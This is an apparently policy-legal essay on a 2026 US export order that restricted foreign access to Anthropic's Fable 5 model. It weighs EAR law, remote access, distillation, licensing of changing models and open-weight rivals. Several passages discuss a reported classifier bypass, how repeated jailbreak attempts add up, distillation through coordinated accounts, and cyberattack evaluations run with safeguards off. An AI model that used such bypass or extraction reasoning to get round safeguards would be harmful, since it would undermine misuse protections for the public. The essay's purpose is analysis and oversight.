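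Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said officials had acted on an assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread, not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

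According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be an odd finding if the old safeguards had justified a worldwide recall. The government could think highly of a safeguard and still want a known gap closed first, particularly when the model is the best in the world at attacking software. But it has not published its evaluation, while Anthropic has published specific results that others can try to reproduce. Based on the public evidence, the reported bypass gave users little they could not already get elsewhere.

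The secrecy also encouraged suspicion about the government's motive. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some observers wondered whether the government was singling the company out. The government could have answered them by publicly explaining why Fable 5 was worse than its rivals.

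### Is the model an item that BIS can control?

The order's legal basis depends on three claims: that the model is an item under the EAR, that giving someone access to it is an export or a release, and that the law allows a restriction on every foreign person in the world. Anthropic complied without challenging any of these claims in court.

The first claim is the easiest to defend. An is-informed letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, even an unlisted one, and unpublished software and technology in the United States are generally subject to the EAR. It therefore did not matter that BIS had never enforced the entry for model weights.

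Mayer Brown questions exactly what the letter controlled. If it controlled the models themselves, this was the first time the department had treated a whole model, not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology under the EAR must relate to another item, and the letter did not name one. The government could answer that the weights are information required to use the model, which is how BIS justified listing weights in 2025.

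Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have been able to use the EAR's exemption for software that a company has made widely available to the public. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them had a copy, so it is hard to describe the software as published. Anthropic would also have had trouble making this argument alongside its best one, that access does not give users the model. If letting people use a model makes it public, then access seems to give it to them.

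### Is access a release?

The letter of 26 June shows that the government read the licence requirement as covering customers' access to the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as permitting trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", and the letter did so by lifting the requirement for a licence to export it. The sentence that imposed the requirement in the earlier letter, as Bloomberg quoted it, refers to exports and transfers of the models and does not mention sending them requests. On a narrower reading, it would have stopped Anthropic from shipping the weights abroad or giving them to foreign staff, but would not have affected ordinary customers.

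The choice between these readings decides who needed a licence:

| Person | If only a transfer of the weights counts | If access counts |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign employee who copies the weights in California | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A foreign employee who only sends requests | No licence | Licence needed |
| A paralegal in Toronto who uses Fable 5 | No licence | Licence needed |
| An American who uses Fable 5 in a Paris hotel | No licence | Probably needed, because the order covered every destination |
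| An American in Ohio | No licence | No licence |

A release has to reveal technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS said in 2014 that a foreign user of a program on an American server receives no software. The House also voted to give BIS new powers to regulate remote access, which suggests it thought BIS needed them.

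The government can reply that the vote is weak evidence, because a bill that only one chamber has passed cannot change the meaning of a 2018 law, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. It can also reply that BIS is able to change its advisory opinions. But companies had arranged their business around these opinions for up to 17 years, and a private letter to one company is a poor way to reverse them.

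A better reply relies on the 2014 opinion's remark about technology. Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers could be controlled, since instructions for a cyberattack may be information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Anthropic's server in Virginia sends such instructions to a customer in Toronto, technology has clearly left the United States.

This argument could support controlling certain answers, but the letter named the models. Nearly all of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with attacking computers, and a lease summary is not an export of cyber technology just because the same model could have produced such technology. For the warehouse robots, the answers are movements such as "keep following", which are not on any control list.

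The government could therefore defend a ban on all access only as a precaution, by arguing that the classifiers could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. That argument depends on how well the classifiers worked, which the two sides disputed. BIS has also said that the mere possibility of receiving technology is not a release.

### Copying a model through its answers

The government could also argue that remote access is in effect a transfer, because a customer with enough answers can obtain something close to the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

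Harvard Law Review compares a model's answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers count as weights.

The comparison works well for a foreign engineer in Seattle but less well for one in Shanghai, because emailing object code abroad is an export. Still, the engineer in Shanghai would have received the program itself, while someone distilling a model has only its output and must supply a second model, the computing power and the training.

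A distilled model is also a different set of weights and may copy only some of the original's skills. BIS seemed to recognise this in January 2025. Its entry for model weights could cover a new model trained heavily on a closed model's unpublished answers, but it did not restrict remote use of the closed model, so BIS did not regard each answer as a piece of the original.

The volume of use also matters. Suppose a rival needs 10 million answers to copy a skill through distillation. A customer who asks 50 questions a day would take nearly 550 years to collect them, so treating that customer as the recipient of the model is hard to justify. It is easier to justify for a company with thousands of coordinated accounts, which could collect the answers much faster. Anthropic can look for such accounts because it sees the requests, and a rule aimed at distillation could limit bulk collection without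 banning low-volume customers.

The possibility of distillation is a good reason to monitor how customers use a hosted model, but it does little to show that every customer has received the model.

### Does a military-intelligence clause support a worldwide ban?

The third claim concerns the order's breadth. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users in named countries, including China and Russia, but the order required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. It still calls a licence requirement this broad "without precedent".

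The best argument for a wider restriction is that a ban on Chinese customers alone would be easy to avoid. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account in Norway under another name. The clause refers to a risk of "diversion", meaning that an item reaches a forbidden user through someone else.

But the officer could just as easily use an account in Ohio, and the order did not cover Americans. A person's nationality is weak evidence of whether they are lending an account to a spy. The letter also did not explain why a lawful customer in Norway posed an unacceptable risk. If the possibility of a false account were enough, BIS could use a clause about a few countries' intelligence services to control almost any online service worldwide.

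The 2018 statute fits the order's reach better because its power over emerging technologies is not limited to certain countries, but relying on it raises a procedural problem. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That may be right for a letter under the EAR, but it doesn't explain why the department could skip a process in the statute.

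Other laws might not have served the government better. Harvard Law Review discusses the emergency powers behind American sanctions, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Those powers do not cover "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and they have no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

The rule on support is a narrower but firmer basis for controlling remote use. It covers services, so BIS would not need to show that anything had been exported. BIS confirmed in 2009 that the rule could apply to a cloud provider, and since 2021 it has covered support for military intelligence in the named countries. It would forbid Anthropic from knowingly serving a Chinese reconnaissance unit, but not from serving everyone else.

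The order therefore had a strong legal basis for covering foreign employees who handled the weights, at least if weights count as technology. It probably could not lawfully cover ordinary customers under the rules at the time, mainly because BIS had said for years that using software remotely was not an export.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claims that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and that the order went beyond what the statutes allow. The company also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction,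 according to The Next Web (2026).

The government withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling in the case has been reported. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted, so a judge might well decide that there was no relief left to grant. Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to impose the requirement again. American courts sometimes hear a case after the government has stopped the disputed conduct if the government could easily resume it, but they don't have to accept a general reservation of rights as enough.

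Whether access is an export thus remains open. The next company to receive such a letter would be in much the same position as Anthropic, with a strong legal argument but very little time and a threat of criminal penalties.

### Licensing a product that changes every week

The order worked as an emergency stop. Both models were unavailable within hours and, unlike users of Nvidia's driver, customers had no old copies to keep using.

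The order worked much less well as a way of deciding whether a model was safe to sell. A licence usually covers an item that stays the same while officials review the application. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. Within 18 days, Anthropic had built and introduced the new classifier and the government had withdrawn the order. An official who began reviewing Fable 5 on 12 June would have been assessing safeguards that no longer existed by the time a decision was due.

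Claude Fable 5 had a different classifier in July than in June but kept the same name, and a later change could make the classifier stricter or more lenient. A licence for "Claude Fable 5" would therefore need to specify which changes required a new application. Anthropic would have had to wait for permission to repair the flaw that worried the government if every change required one, but could have weakened the classifier after getting the licence if none did.

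A single test result isn't enough to judge how well a hosted model is protected. Suppose a classifier stops a technique 99% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it can notice someone who makes 100 attempts. The protection comes from both the classifier and the monitoring, so an official who tested only the classifier would overestimate or underestimate it.

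Licensing the way a developer runs a model would be more practical than licensing a particular version of it. A licence could require outside testing, monitoring for misuse, and prompt repair of serious flaws. It could also let the developer change classifiers freely as long as they still passed the tests. Anthropic's three commitments resemble such conditions, but their exact terms are secret and they bind only one company.

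Such a licence would also need a standard for which flaws are serious. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass in the Amazon report would score very low on the first point. Developers benefit from low scores, so someone else should do the scoring.

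The government may be moving towards general rules. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing the most advanced models. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process in which developers can give officials access up to 30 days before a release. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process. That warning makes the process not very voluntary, and companies still can't look up what would trigger a letter. In August a group of senators objected to the order's process and transparency in a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026).

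### Why the order could not have recalled downloaded weights

The shutdown depended on Anthropic holding the only working copies of the model. If customers had downloaded the weights, Lutnick could have sent the same letter and Anthropic could have stopped new downloads, but existing copies would have kept running. A new classifier would not have helped, because the owner of a copy decides which filters to run with it.

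The government would struggle even to address an order to the owners, because it would have to find them and many would be abroad. If Anthropic had published the weights, they would also generally have fallen outside the EAR, so no licence requirement would have applied. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain weights after publication.

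On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and said it would publish them by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of the model's ability to attack computers. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed every step in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

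The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do, so an ordinary customer would have got less help than these figures suggest. Kimi K3 was weaker, but no government could withdraw it once people had the weights. If researchers found a way around its safeguards, Moonshot could publish a corrected version but could not make people use it.

The June order may also have made downloaded models more attractive. Businesses in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and usually had no claim for compensation, and the French president said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries GPS in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own system. A logistics company that had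 watched the shutdown might reasonably prefer robots that run entirely on weights it holds itself, even if the hosted model were better, because neither the maker nor the maker's government could switch them off.
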